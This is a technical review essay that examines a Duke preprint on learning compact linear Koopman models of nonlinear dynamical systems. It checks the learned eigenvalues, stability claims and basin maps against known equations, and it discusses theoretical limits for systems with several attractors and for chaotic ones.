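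Lu and colleagues tested this on a system with a known answer, a simulated cloud of particles obeying the damped Duffing equation. They gave the program ten snapshots, taken every half unit of time from 0 to 4.5, without identifying which point in one snapshot corresponded to which in the next. They then extended the forecast to time 12.

The three learned variables match the count suggested above: one is nearly constant and separates the two basins, and two describe a decaying oscillation. Their eigenvalues were close to the correct values. The nearly constant variable had an eigenvalue of 0.010 instead of 0, and the oscillation had a frequency of 1.481 instead of 1.392, about 6 percent too high. The error in the first eigenvalue makes little difference by time 12, but because the eigenvalue is positive, the variable would grow to 2.7 times its size over 100 units of time. The Duke penalty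 on growing modes discourages this kind of error.

Lu and colleagues compared their linear model's forecasts with those of scNODE, a method whose latent variables follow a nonlinear neural network. Both methods used three latent variables. The error, roughly the distance the predicted points would have to move to match the true ones, was 0.059 for the linear model and 0.108 for scNODE. In a second version, they replaced the two state variables with 64 noisy measurements derived from them, and the errors were 0.018 for the linear model and 0.028 for scNODE.

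Lu and colleagues' result does not prove that three variables would have been enough for the Duke group. If a model swaps two particles, sending each to the valley where the other should go, the cloud looks the same and the error does not change. The Duke model has to get each particle right. Lu and colleagues also allow a constant term in their equations, which is equivalent to a fourth variable that never changes. Still, their result makes it harder to treat the need for six variables as a property of the Duffing oscillator. The Duke model may need six partly because it follows individual particles across the ridge.

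### What the university announced

In its announcement, Duke Pratt School of Engineering claims more for the method than the preprint supports. It says the AI can take a system with "hundreds, if not thousands, of variables" and describe it with a smaller set of simple rules. The largest system in the preprint has 40 variables, and the method increased the number of dimensions for six of the nine systems. The school also says that linear models of very complex systems can need hundreds or thousands of equations. That claim is reasonable, since one model of the Duffing oscillator, which has only two variables, uses 1,000 functions.

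The announcement also says that in many cases the new models were more than ten times smaller than those of earlier machine-learning approaches. Moore and colleagues cite six earlier model sizes in their introduction. Three are more than ten times larger than the Duke models: 100 and 1,000 for the Duffing oscillator, and 100 for the Van der Pol oscillator. The other three are between 3.5 and 9.3 times larger. The preprint gives no earlier sizes for the remaining seven systems, so its figures support the claim in only three comparisons, on two systems.

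An image caption in the announcement is more misleading. It describes a graph of "recorded temperatures" around the globe at a fixed latitude, next to the model's version, and says that the model accurately predicts the fluctuations. The preprint contains no test on measured weather or climate data. Its only atmospheric data come from Lorenz-96, which the group simulated on a computer. The 40 values in Lorenz-96 represent an unspecified atmospheric quantity at points on an idealised circle.

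## Reading the equations: frequencies, attractors and stability

The individual entries of the learned matrix G mean little. Replacing the latent variables with weighted sums of them, and adjusting the encoder and decoder to match, would change the entries of G but not the forecasts. The eigenvalues would also stay the same, so Moore and colleagues interpret their models using the eigenvalues and the corresponding eigenfunctions.

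Finding an eigenfunction means finding a weighted sum of the latent variables whose rate of change is a multiple of itself. Here is a small example with a pendulum's rates:

z₁' = −0.1·z₁ + 3.13·z₂

z₂' = −3.13·z₁ − 0.1·z₂

Each equation contains both variables. Now let φ = z₁ − i·z₂, where i is the square root of −1. Combining the two equations gives

φ' = (−0.1 + 3.13i)·φ

so φ is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue −0.1 + 3.13i. Its size, |φ| = √(z₁² + z₂²), shrinks at a rate of 0.1 per second. Its phase, the angle of φ in the complex plane, turns by 3.13 radians per second. The combination z₁ + i·z₂ turns the other way at the same speed, which is why every oscillation contributes a pair of eigenvalues.

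The encoder computes z from measurements, so each φ is also a function of the pendulum's angle and speed. One can draw its size and phase as two maps. Mauroy and Mezić (2014) explain in *Global stability analysis using the eigenfunctions of the Koopman operator* that states on the same contour of the size map approach the attractor in step. If the attractor is a limit cycle, states on the same contour of the phase map end up moving around it together.

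### Checking the spectra against the equations

The preprint shows the learned eigenvalues as points on graphs, without numbers. Moore and colleagues do describe what kinds of modes they found, and for the simulated systems a reader can compare those descriptions with eigenvalues calculated from the known equations:

| System | Modes in the learned model | Eigenvalues from the equations |
|---|---|---|
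| Pendulum | A decaying oscillation and a faster pure decay | −0.1 ± 3.13i |
| Van der Pol circuit | A steady oscillation and a pure decay | Depend on ν, which the preprint does not give |
| Nested limit cycles | A steady oscillation and a pure decay | ±i, with −0.22 at the outer circle and −0.07 at the inner one |
| Duffing oscillator | Two decaying oscillations, a pure decay and a static mode | −0.25 ± 1.39i in both valleys |
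| Magnetic mass-spring-damper | Two decaying oscillations, a pure decay and a static mode | −0.25 ± 5.00i at one resting place, −0.25 ± 7.54i at the other |

The pendulum is the easiest to work out. With sin θ replaced by θ, as before, its equation is θ'' = −9.81θ − 0.2θ'. A motion proportional to e^(μt) satisfies this equation only if

μ² + 0.2μ + 9.81 = 0

which gives μ = −0.1 ± 3.13i. As mentioned earlier, the linear description near a stable resting point extends to its whole basin, and Mauroy and Mezić prove that the eigenvalues stay the same throughout. The nonlinearity changes the shape of the eigenfunctions and leaves the rates alone. The Duke model's oscillating pair should therefore lie at −0.1 ± 3.13i, even though the model covers wide swings. Its real parts are indeed negative, and |φ| is smallest where the pendulum hangs still.

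The linearised pendulum has no third eigenvalue, but multiplying its oscillating pair of eigenfunctions together gives another eigenfunction, |φ|², with an eigenvalue of −0.2. This mode would be purely real, have its minimum at the same resting state and decay twice as fast as the oscillation, which fits everything the group reports about the third mode. If this reading is right, the three equations describe a single independent oscillation, and the third variable is its squared amplitude. The decoder could well use that variable, because the timing of a swing depends on its amplitude.

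For a limit cycle, the imaginary eigenvalues give its frequency, and a negative real eigenvalue gives the average rate at which a small deviation from the cycle shrinks. In the Van der Pol circuit, the frequency is about 1 and the decay rate is about ν when ν is small. The preprint specifies only that ν is positive, so readers can't check the learned decay rate from the paper alone.

The nested system allows a check on the learned eigenvalues. A small deviation from the outer circle shrinks at a rate of 2/9, or about 0.22 per second, and one from the inner circle at 2/27, or about 0.07 per second. The Duke model has only one decaying mode for both circles. One mode can be enough because the first rate is exactly three times the second, so the cube of a deviation from the inner circle also shrinks at about 0.22 per second. A learned eigenvalue near −0.22 would therefore fit both circles.

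For the Duffing oscillator, let u be the distance from the bottom of a valley. For small u, the equation becomes u'' = −2u − 0.5u', and the same method gives the eigenvalues −0.25 ± 1.39i. The two valleys share these values because they are mirror images, but the learned model has two oscillations with different frequencies and decay rates. Products of eigenfunctions could again explain this. The square of the valley's eigenfunction has the eigenvalues −0.5 ± 2.78i, and its squared magnitude has −0.5. Together with the original pair and a static mode at zero, these make six eigenvalues, with the same mix of types that Moore and colleagues report.

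This is an inference that the numerical eigenvalues would confirm or refute. If it is correct, the six equations contain one independent oscillation and a label for which valley the system is in, which is close to what Lu and colleagues obtained with three learned variables.

The magnetic mass-spring-damper has the same mix of modes as the Duffing oscillator, but the modes probably mean something different. The magnetic system oscillates at different frequencies around its two resting places, 5.00 and 7.54 radians per second, so each learned oscillation may belong to one of them. Moore and colleagues argue that the learned modes allow direct comparison between systems, and they found very similar modes in the laboratory pendulum. But counting modes would put the Duffing oscillator and the magnetic system in the same class, so distinguishing them requires comparing their eigenvalues.

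### Quantities that can only fall

Decaying modes also show where a system settles. A Lyapunov function is a non-negative quantity that never rises as the system moves. The energy of the damped pendulum, measured from its value at the bottom, is an example, because friction only reduces it. Most systems have no obvious Lyapunov function, and there is no general method for finding one.

Any decaying eigenfunction supplies one. If φ̄ is the complex conjugate of φ, the product rule gives

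d|φ|²/dt = φ'·φ̄ + φ·φ̄' = (μ + μ̄)·|φ|² = 2·Re(μ)·|φ|²

and therefore

d|φ|/dt = Re(μ)·|φ|

|φ| keeps falling throughout the motion, even at the turning points, where ω is zero and the pendulum's energy stops falling for an instant. Each contour of |φ| therefore encloses a region that the motion cannot leave. Every trajectory approaches the states where |φ| is zero, so low values on the map mark the attractor.

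The zero set can be larger than the attractor, though. Mauroy and Mezić's rule of thumb is that isolating an attractor typically takes as many decaying eigenfunctions as there are state variables, minus the dimension of the attractor. A resting point has dimension zero, so the pendulum needs two eigenfunctions, and the complex pair supplies them. A limit cycle has dimension one, so the Van der Pol circuit needs one, which its model has.

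The nerve cell has four state variables, so it takes three decaying modes to isolate its limit cycle. Its Duke model has a steady oscillation and only one decaying mode. The zero set of one real function in a four-dimensional space is usually three-dimensional, so it can include many states that are not on the cycle. Even an exact decaying mode would show only that the cell approaches this larger set. *Data-driven Koopman mode approximation* uses the term "semi-Lyapunov function" for a function that may be zero away from the resting point.

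Deka, Valle and Tomlin (2022), in *Koopman-based Neural Lyapunov functions for general attractors*, had already used neural networks to build Lyapunov functions for systems with limit cycles. According to Moore and colleagues, that approach needed a larger linear model and further refinement after training, while their own method produces the functions directly. For the Van der Pol circuit, the size of the one decaying mode is enough to identify the limit cycle.

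### Tests on recorded motion

In the latent equations, a mode whose eigenvalue has a negative real part always decays. But the values of φ that the encoder computes from successive measurements may not shrink as they would under the equations. To check this, the group ran the encoder along trajectories from the test data and plotted |φ| over time.

For the pendulum, both Lyapunov functions fell exponentially towards zero, and the trajectory drawn on the map moved to the minimum. For the nerve cell, |φ| fell exponentially as the cell approached its regular firing. The map of this function over the cell's state variables is intricate, and no one has derived a formula for it.

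As with the forecasts, the test on the laboratory's magnetic pendulum matters most. The minima of the learned functions again coincided with the pendulum's resting states, and the recorded motion approached them. The group shows similar plots for other systems.

These are reasonable tests, but Moore and colleagues show the results as curves and do not report how many test runs they checked or how often |φ| rose. With noisy measurements it must sometimes rise, since near rest the true value is almost zero and measurement errors dominate. A more informative test would compare how fast |φ| falls with the rate given by the eigenvalue. For example, the size of the pendulum's oscillating mode should fall by a factor of 7.4 over 20 seconds.

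The paper's stated criterion for stability is also too weak. It says that if a function is never negative and never rises on the data, the system is asymptotically stable, meaning that it returns to its attractor after a disturbance. A positive constant function meets both conditions for any system. The energy of a frictionless pendulum also meets them, although the pendulum never comes to rest. The observed exponential fall is much better evidence of stability than the criterion requires.

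### A map of where each motion ends

A static mode has almost the same value throughout a trajectory. Suppose it equals 1 at the bottom of the Duffing oscillator's right valley and −1 at the bottom of the left one. Any starting state where it equals 1 must then lead to the right valley. The encoder can compute this value without simulating the motion. *Data-driven Koopman mode approximation* states the general result that if an eigenfunction keeps its value forever and is continuous at a stable resting point, it is constant over that point's whole basin.

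The learned eigenvalue is close to zero but not exactly zero, which makes little difference. At −0.001, the mode would lose 5 percent of its value in 50 seconds, and the two valleys would still be easy to tell apart. The mode's values are less reliable near the border between the basins, because a continuous function cannot jump from one basin's value to the other's.

For the Duffing oscillator, the map shows two interlocking spirals. A particle that starts with little energy stays in its valley. With more energy it crosses the ridge once and stops on the other side, and with still more it crosses twice and stops in the original valley. The destination therefore alternates as the starting energy increases, and the resulting bands wind around both valleys.

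For the magnetic mass-spring-damper, the static mode reproduced the very unequal sizes of the two basins. The group also mapped the laboratory pendulum's basins and overlaid a recorded trajectory, which stayed inside its estimated basin.

One trajectory is limited evidence for a map, especially if it starts far from the border. For the simulated systems, the Duke group could have chosen a grid of starting states, simulated each one and counted how often the map gave the right destination. Williams and colleagues reported such a count for their Duffing map, but the Duke group did not report one.

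The algorithm in *Data-driven Koopman mode approximation* that roughly recovered the Duffing basins from two modes works without building a forecasting model. It takes 10,000 randomly chosen states, each paired with the state one second later, and starts with two networks that compute arbitrary functions of the state. In each round, it trains each network to output at every starting state what its previous version output at the later state. Repeating this advances the functions through time, so the parts that decay disappear and the static part remains. An oscillation in a valley, for example, shrinks to 78 percent of its size each second, so only four millionths of it would remain after the experiment's 50 rounds.

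The computation took about eight minutes on a laptop. Advancing the two resulting functions by one more second and correcting for their eigenvalues changed them by 10 and 5.7 percent. The paper states that the experiment is not a "certified region-of-attraction computation". The Duke model also forecasts the motion, but it was trained on much longer recordings. Without a similar error measure for the Duke model's eigenfunctions, there is no way to tell which method produces the better map.

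### Slow modes in a system that keeps switching

Friction eventually brings the Duffing particle to rest, so its final resting point never changes. Other systems keep switching between two conditions. In those systems, a slowly changing eigenfunction can show which condition the system is in and perhaps give warning of the next switch. In *Learning and Predicting the Nonlinear Variability of X-ray Binaries*, Miao, Shang and colleagues (2026) tried this on 4U 1705-44, a neutron star that draws gas from a companion star. Its X-ray brightness has switched between a low and a high state more than 50 times in about 30 years of observations.

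They used extended dynamic mode decomposition, the dictionary method described earlier, with 50 successive brightness values, covering roughly 110 days, as the dictionary. They fitted the matrix to the earlier part of the record and computed its slowest eigenfunction on the later part. The sign of the eigenfunction separated the low states from the high ones and changed days to weeks before the brightness left its usual range. With only five values, about ten days of history, the eigenfunction also responded to ordinary fluctuations and gave many false alarms.

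In a simulated Duffing oscillator that an outside force keeps in chaotic motion, the sign also tended to change before the particle switched sides. But a different dictionary, which included sines and cosines of the brightness values, worked best there, so a user may need to find a new dictionary for each system.

The warning time for the star may be overstated. Miao and colleagues smoothed the brightness record using measurements from both before and after each moment. They removed the later measurements for their direct brightness forecasts, but they do not describe doing so for the eigenfunction test. If the later measurements stayed in, the eigenfunction's values before the switch already included some information about it.

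### What the stability guarantee covers

According to its abstract, the preprint offers "empirical stability guarantees". In mathematics, a stability guarantee covers every state in a region, including those that nobody has recorded. A test on recordings can support a weaker, statistical statement. For example, if |φ| fell along all of 240 randomly started runs, one could say with 95 percent confidence that it would fail to fall for at most about 1.2 percent of starting states drawn the same way. That is useful evidence, but a small basin around another attractor could still lie within the 1.2 percent.

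The pendulum is a simple case where the claim goes too far. Moore and colleagues write that their test confirms that the downward position is "globally asymptotically stable", meaning that every starting state leads there. Almost every one does, but a pendulum balanced exactly upright at rest never falls, and one that starts with exactly the right speed climbs towards the top forever. These exceptions form a thin curve on the map of angles and speeds, so a randomly chosen starting state will practically never be one of them.

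This gap is unlikely to show up in recordings. A pendulum that starts at rest a millionth of a degree from the top falls in about six seconds. |φ| should drop by a factor of only 1.8 in that time, so the test would look normal. At the exact top, however, the state never changes, so |φ| cannot fall and would have to be zero. It would also have to be large right beside the top, which is impossible for a continuous function such as the encoder's.

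The theory has the same restriction. Mauroy and Mezić require continuous eigenfunctions on a region that no trajectory leaves, and their result for limit cycles does not apply if that region contains an unstable resting point. The Van der Pol circuit has one at the centre of its cycle, so a precise stability claim would have to exclude that point and the area immediately around it.

Stronger guarantees are possible when the equations are known. Bierwart and Mauroy (2026), in *Error bounds on analytic Koopman-based Lyapunov functions*, write that Lyapunov functions built from approximate eigenfunctions "must be validated". They approximate the eigenfunctions with polynomials, bound the error, and use that bound to find a region guaranteed to lie within the basin.

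One of their examples is x' = −x + 2x², whose resting point at zero attracts every starting value from −1 up to, but not including, 0.5. The exact eigenfunction is x/(1 − 2x). They show that a polynomial of degree 70 approximates it with an error of less than 0.00000012 anywhere within 0.39 of the resting point. Their guarantee cannot extend beyond that distance, so it does not cover the starting values between −1 and −0.39. They acknowledge that their results are conservative.

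Deka and colleagues can also prove a Lyapunov function correct, but only if the system's equations are polynomials and the method uses polynomials instead of neural networks. The Duffing and Van der Pol oscillators have polynomial equations, so the Duke group could have compared its learned functions with proven ones for both. The laboratory pendulum came with no equations, so the practical option there is to test the learned function on more recordings.

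## What a small linear model cannot represent: several attractors and chaos

The basin map of the Duffing oscillator comes from a static mode that has one value in the left valley and another in the right. An exact mode of this kind would have to jump at the border between the basins. The usual neural networks are continuous, so none can be an exact linear model of this system, however many latent variables it has.

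### One code for two valleys

The proof starts at the top of the ridge, x = 0. A particle balanced there stays put, but a slight push sends it down one side. This resting point is called a saddle because some motions approach it and others leave it. With the group's friction, the equation near the top is x'' = x − 0.5x'. Its eigenvalues are 0.78, which corresponds to a growing motion, and −1.28, which corresponds to a decaying one.

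Exactly two paths lead away from the saddle, one on each side. A particle on the right-hand path starts from rest at the top and loses energy to friction, so it can never get back over the ridge and comes to rest in the right valley. The other path is the mirror image and ends in the left valley.

Now follow a static eigenfunction φ along the right-hand path. Its value never changes on the way. Traced backwards in time, the path comes as close to the saddle as one likes, so a continuous φ must have the same value at the saddle as on the path. Traced forwards, the path approaches the bottom of the right valley, so φ has that value there too. The same reasoning applies on the left, and therefore

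φ(left valley) = φ(saddle) = φ(right valley)

A decaying eigenfunction φ has the same problem. If φ shrinks at a rate of 0.25 per second, it was 148 times as large 20 seconds earlier and 22,000 times as large 40 seconds earlier. But 40 seconds earlier the particle was very close to the saddle, where a continuous function stays close to one finite value. So φ must be zero along the whole path and at both ends.

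The other kinds of mode fail for similar reasons. Any solution of linear equations that approaches a fixed value in both the distant past and the distant future must be constant. An exact continuous encoder therefore gives the same code to the saddle, both valleys and every state on the two paths between them, so the decoder must return the same position for x = 1 and x = −1. If the two valleys are equally common in the data, the position with the smallest mean squared error is x = 0, the top of the ridge, where the particle almost never comes to rest.

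### The general theorem

Liu and colleagues, who supplied the earlier linear description of a limit cycle, prove a general version of this result about limit sets. A trajectory's limit set contains the states it keeps returning to, ever more closely, as time goes on. Resting points and limit cycles are both limit sets. This includes unstable resting points, because a trajectory that starts exactly on one stays there.

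The theorem applies to a connected region of states under three conditions. First, a continuous encoder must turn the motion into an exact linear system with finitely many variables. Second, every trajectory must stay within a bounded, closed part of the region. Third, there must be countably many limit sets, meaning one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. The encoder then maps all the limit sets onto the same set of codes, so if there is more than one limit set, some different states must share a code.

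A linear model with a continuous encoder can have only one basin, because bounded motions of a linear system stay close together if they start close together. In the Duffing oscillator, two particles on either side of a basin border start almost together but end in different valleys. Because the encoder is continuous, their codes would also start almost together, and would then have to stay together. This makes each basin in the latent space closed, meaning that it includes its own edge. Wacław Sierpiński showed in 1918 that a connected region of this kind cannot be split into several separate closed pieces, even countably many, which rules out a second basin.

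The theorem also applies to Duke systems other than those with two resting places. The Van der Pol circuit has a limit cycle around an unstable resting point at the origin. An exact continuous linear model of the whole plane would have to give the entire cycle the same code as the resting point, so the decoder could not tell where in the cycle the circuit was. This is why the earlier limit-cycle example had to leave out the origin. Such a model of the damped pendulum would likewise have to give the hanging and upright positions the same code.

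The nested limit cycles are affected even when the origin is excluded. The size of the latent oscillation could distinguish the inner cycle from the outer one, but it stays constant along each trajectory. Because trajectories lead from the unstable middle circle to both of the others, a continuous encoder would have to assign all three circles the same latent size. The learned size can therefore only approximate a jump at the middle circle.

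### A counterexample and what it changes

Liu and colleagues recount that, before this theorem, a 2016 paper by Brunton and colleagues claimed that no system with several isolated resting points has a one-to-one linear description. Craig Bakker and colleagues disproved this in 2019 with a discontinuous description of a one-variable system, and conjectured that the discontinuities would lie at the basin borders. Philip Arathoon and Matthew Kvalheim then built a smooth two-variable system with two isolated resting points and a smooth, one-to-one linear description.

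Their example breaks the second condition because some of its trajectories are unbounded both forward and backward in time. It shows that several resting points alone do not rule out an exact model. This result does not apply to the Duffing oscillator or the damped pendulum, where friction keeps the motion bounded.

The third condition is also needed. The system x' = 0, y' = −y is already linear, so its two variables describe it exactly. Each trajectory keeps its starting value of x and settles on the line y = 0, so the system has uncountably many resting points, one for each value of x.

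### More data and longer windows

Liu and colleagues also consider programs that learn the encoder from measurements, which test only finitely many states. They prove that if the time between measurements is short enough and the measured states eventually fill the region densely, then for any continuous encoder that tells two limit sets apart, some finite number of measurements will rule out a perfect fit. Eventually only encoders that merge the limit sets can still fit perfectly, so more data push an algorithm that requires zero error towards the collapse.

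The Duke method does not achieve zero error, and its loss also penalises bad forecasts of the measured state. A collapsed encoder would forecast the two valleys badly, so training can reach a lower loss with a useful encoding and small errors in the latent equations. The theorem does not estimate how large those errors must be.

The delay window does not avoid the problem by itself either. In a noise-free system, the present state determines its recent past, so both the window and the encoder's output are continuous functions of the state. The argument also applies directly to windows. A particle at rest in the right valley produces a window of copies of x = 1, one in the left valley produces copies of x = −1, and one on the ridge produces copies of x = 0. The windows recorded along the two downhill paths connect these three, just as the states did.

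### How a continuous network can still predict well

The obstacle is the combination of exactness and continuity. Linear equations alone can cope with two attractors, as a one-variable relative of the Duffing oscillator shows:

x' = x − x³

It rests at −1, 0 and 1, and the middle point is unstable. Liu and colleagues describe it, apart from x = 0, with the variable y = 1/x² − 1, which obeys y' = −2y. This variable does not distinguish 0.5 from −0.5. Adding the sign of x, written s, gives two exact linear equations:

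s' = 0

y' = −2y

The state is x = s/√(1 + y), where the sign s determines which attractor the state approaches and y measures how far x is from it. At x = 0, s jumps from −1 to 1 and y is infinite.

A continuous network can replace the jump with a steep slope. For example, s could rise steadily from −1 at x = −0.01 to 1 at x = 0.01. If the starting points are spread evenly between −2 and 2, only half a percent of them lie on the slope, and s is exactly constant for the rest. A particle that starts at 0.001 has s = 0.1, which climbs to 1 in about 2.3 units of time as the particle moves away from zero, violating s' = 0. The network must also cap y, which would be 9,999 at x = 0.01. Making the slope ten times steeper leaves a tenth as many starting points on it, so the average error can be made as small as one likes, but not zero.

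The limited length of a forecast also helps. Over any finite time, where the particle ends up depends continuously on where it starts, and the jump appears only in the limit of infinite time. Near the top of the Duffing ridge, small differences grow at a rate of 0.78 per second, or about six-million-fold in 20 seconds. At the end of the Duke training horizon, only particles that started within roughly a millionth of a unit of the border are still on the ridge. No method could forecast those from real measurements, because even a tiny error could put the measured starting point on the wrong side of the border.

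So the theorem is compatible with the good Duffing forecasts, which the group showed for chosen examples, but it affects claims about the whole state space. An eigenfunction from a continuous encoder must be wrong somewhere near each border between basins, and the width of the strip where it is wrong depends on how steep a slope the network has learned. With weaker friction, the particle crosses the ridge more often, the bands of the basin map get thinner, and more starting states lie near a border.

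### Different variables for different basins

Another approach lets each basin use its own set of latent variables. *Sparse Koopman Autoencoders Identify Local Dynamical Regimes in Multibasin Systems* (2026) uses 256 latent variables and penalises nonzero ones during training, so that around 60 percent are exactly zero at a typical state. The set of nonzero variables, called the support, can differ between basins. One matrix still advances all 256 variables, but a zero variable contributes nothing, so the support determines which columns of the matrix are used.

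The main version produces zeros by shrinking every value toward zero by a threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, for example, 0.1 becomes 0 and 0.5 becomes 0.35. A second version uses an ordinary network whose last layer turns negative values into zeros. The comparison model has a dense code, in which practically none of the latent variables are zero.

The tests covered 15 artificial two-variable systems with three to eight basins each, and ten chaotic systems from a public collection. Each model was trained on each system 15 times from different random starting weights, and no model received basin labels. The table gives the mean squared forecasting errors. Its last column shows how many of the 225 training runs on the multibasin systems ended with exactly one family of similar supports per basin.

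| Model | Several basins, 100 steps | Several basins, 1,000 steps | Chaotic, 100 steps | Chaotic, 4,000 steps | Runs matching the basins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, with shrinking | 0.029 | 0.106 | 0.00008 | 1.27 | 175 |
| Sparse, ordinary network | 0.027 | 0.090 | 0.00023 | 1.60 | 158 |
| Dense | 0.654 | 2.91 | 0.0062 | 1.97 | 0 |

At 1,000 steps, the dense model's error on the multibasin systems was 23 to 32 times that of the sparse models. The gap was much smaller for long forecasts of chaotic systems, where 4,000 steps cover about four of the systems' main cycles.

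The forecasts also depend on the supports. In one trained model, setting the largest latent variable to zero at the start raised the accumulated error over 21 steps from 0.011 to 0.67. Moving the nonzero values to randomly chosen other variables raised the error to about 2,000.

The test of the basin matches used only states deep inside their basins. Near the borders, the supports became fragmented or unstable. In one of the 15 systems, a Duffing oscillator with three valleys, none of the models matched the basins in any run.

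These models do not contradict the theorem, because shrinking is continuous and so the encoder is still continuous. Most of the long forecasts also depend on decoding the forecast and encoding the result again, usually every ten steps, which the Duke method does not do. This allows the support to change and makes the complete forecast a nonlinear calculation with short linear stretches. When the linear equations ran for 1,000 steps without this correction, the error of the shrinking model was 40 instead of 0.098. Training on longer sequences reduced it only to 25.

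It is also less clear than it appears from the table how much of the gain comes from sparsity. The dense model used a smooth function in its hidden layers. Replacing that function with one that sets negative values to zero, while keeping the code dense, cut the error at 1,000 steps from 2.91 to 0.229. Making the code sparse reduced the error to 0.116, and adding the penalty on nonzero variables reduced it to 0.090, but the penalty made a statistically significant difference in only one system. On five of the ten chaotic systems, extended dynamic mode decomposition with the same kind of re-encoding beat every sparse model at every horizon.

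For the Duffing oscillator, the Duke group uses six variables and forecasts the motion without restarting the linear equations. The sparse models use 256 variables for systems of the same size and restart the equations every few steps. They label the basin explicitly but lack the small set of eigenvalues that made the Duke models appealing.

Bokor, Cary and colleagues (2026), in *fSRD*, use several matrices instead of one. They argue that one finite set of observables can recover only local or partial linear descriptions of a system with several attractors. Their program divides the states into regions, fits a linear model to each and blends the models using a decision tree with gradual boundaries. Earlier methods of this type required the user to mark out the regions. Each matrix has its own set of eigenvalues, which describes only part of the motion.

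### Why chaos has no finite list of frequencies

A system is chaotic when its motion stays within bounds but small differences between starting states grow exponentially on average. The Lyapunov time is how long a difference takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Chaos limits every forecasting method because small measurement errors grow too, and it causes additional problems for linear models.

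A linear model's forecast combines a fixed set of oscillations, each of which keeps its size, decays or grows. Bounded motion that never dies out requires steady oscillations. A few of these produce only a few distinct frequencies, but a typical chaotic signal, like the hiss of a waterfall, has a continuous spectrum: its frequencies fill a whole range, and no single one accounts for a measurable share of the signal. In *ResKoopNet*, Xu, Shao and colleagues (2025) write the future of an observable as a sum over eigenvalues plus an integral over the continuous part of the spectrum. A finite matrix has eigenvalues for the sum but nothing that corresponds exactly to the integral.

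Suppose eleven cosine waves of equal size, with frequencies 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and so on up to 2.0, are added together. They start in step, drift apart, and soon largely cancel. After 62.8 units of time they are back in step, and the sum returns to its starting value. With 101 frequencies spaced 0.01 apart, the return takes 628 units. With a continuous range of frequencies, the sum never returns to that value. A chaotic system can lose all trace of its starting state in this way while it keeps moving as vigorously as before, and a finite set of steady oscillations can only imitate this for a while. More latent variables make the imitation last longer, but each frequency takes two of them, so 101 frequencies need 202.

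The frictionless pendulum's continuous range of frequencies has a simpler cause. Each of its trajectories has one basic frequency, which varies from one trajectory to another, whereas a single chaotic trajectory contains a whole continuous range.

A model can instead use decaying oscillations, so its forecast fades to the system's average. Training on squared errors encourages this. Once the starting state no longer helps predict a chaotic system, forecasting the average gives a mean squared error equal to the system's variance, while forecasting a realistic but unrelated trajectory gives twice that. The faded forecast therefore scores better, although it no longer looks like the system's motion.

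Liu and colleagues also apply their theorem to the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection with a butterfly-shaped chaotic attractor and three unstable resting points. They conclude that no continuous, one-to-one linear description exists. Their third condition is doubtful here, because a chaotic attractor of this kind contains uncountably many different limit sets. Their conclusion still follows from the path argument. A path that leaves an unstable resting point and stays bounded must have a constant code. If the path also passes close to every part of the attractor, the whole attractor has the same code as that resting point, so the description is not one-to-one.

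### The Duke group's two chaotic systems

For the double pendulum, Moore and colleagues found little relation between the prediction error and the number of latent variables, so they could not use their rule to choose that number. They attribute this to the spectral properties of chaotic systems.

The Duke team also trained its chaotic models on much shorter forecasts, 3 seconds for the double pendulum and 0.8 time units for chaotic Lorenz-96, compared with 11 time units for the periodic version. Sakata and colleagues simulated the same chaotic version and put its Lyapunov time at about 0.60 time units. The Duke forecast therefore covers about 1.3 Lyapunov times, in which a small error grows roughly fourfold. The encoder's window was also 0.8 time units long, so the model received as much history as it had to forecast.

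Moore and colleagues still call the models interpretable and accurate. The published examples follow the true motion well within these horizons, which supports "accurate" over short times, but "interpretable" is harder to justify. In a damped pendulum, the learned frequency approximates a real property of the system. But if a chaotic system has only a continuous spectrum, apart from its constant average, a learned frequency is one sample from a range, and another model of the same data could use different samples and forecast equally well.

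### Testing whether a mode is real

This difficulty is related to the problem of false modes, also called spectral pollution. These modes can appear even while the model's one-step forecasts improve, because a weak false mode hardly affects the average error.

Matthew Colbrook and Alex Townsend developed a test for them. Every candidate mode consists of an observable g and a factor λ by which g should multiply at each step. The test compares the actual next value, Kg, with the predicted one, λg:

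residual = ‖Kg − λg‖ / ‖g‖

The double bars denote size over all the data. If g is 1, 2 and −1 at three moments and λ is 0.9, the predicted next values are 0.9, 1.8 and −0.9. With actual values of 0.9, 1.7 and −0.8, the predictions are off by 0, 0.1 and 0.1, and the residual is √0.02/√6, or about 0.06.

For a system that has settled on its attractor, the residual also limits how fast the error in a steady mode can grow. With a residual of 0.01, the error is at most 10 percent of the mode's size after ten steps and at most 100 percent after a hundred. This makes the test useful for chaotic systems, which may have no eigenfunctions except constants but do have observables that behave almost like eigenfunctions for a limited time.

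Because the test can remove false modes from a finished model but cannot add missing ones, Xu and colleagues train a network to make the residuals small. They report that their method captured the full spectrum of a frictionless pendulum with far fewer observables than filtering required.

Sakata and colleagues, whose relative error is this residual, also asked whether larger models really do help with chaos. They compared training on residuals with training on the ordinary latent error, using six chaotic systems, five model sizes and five random seeds for each. The largest models had 16 times as many latent variables as inputs. For each size they tested forecasts from 3,000 starting points and measured how long the error stayed below half of the system's typical variation. The table gives these times in Lyapunov times, for the smallest and the largest models:

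| System | Latent variables | Trained on latent error | Trained on residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rössler | 30 to 480 | 0.16 to 0.42 | 0.26 to 0.68 |
| Lorenz | 30 to 480 | 0.19 to 0.37 | 0.34 to 1.01 |
| Duffing with an outside force | 30 to 480 | 0.11 to 0.30 | 0.29 to 1.46 |
| Mackey–Glass | 30 to 480 | 0.07 to 0.40 | 0.20 to 0.92 |
| Lorenz-96 | 40 to 640 | 0.09 to 0.22 | 0.20 to 0.27 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 64 to 1,024 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.27 to 0.61 |

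Larger models forecast accurately for longer in every system, but the gain was small for Lorenz-96, where even a model with 640 latent variables was accurate for only about 0.16 time units.

Median forecasting errors, measured 0.5 to 0.7 Lyapunov times ahead, also fell from the smallest models to the largest, by 10 to 76 percent with training on residuals and by 2 to 52 percent with training on the latent error. With residuals, the error fell at every increase in size for four of the six systems. With the latent error, it did so only for the forced Duffing oscillator. In the other five systems, half of the increases in size raised the median error, sometimes only slightly.

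These results suggest that the weak relation between size and error for the double pendulum may come partly from training as well as from chaos, because the Duke loss includes an ordinary latent error and no residual term. The comparison is loose, since the Duke method also trains on decoded forecasts many steps ahead and used real measurements.

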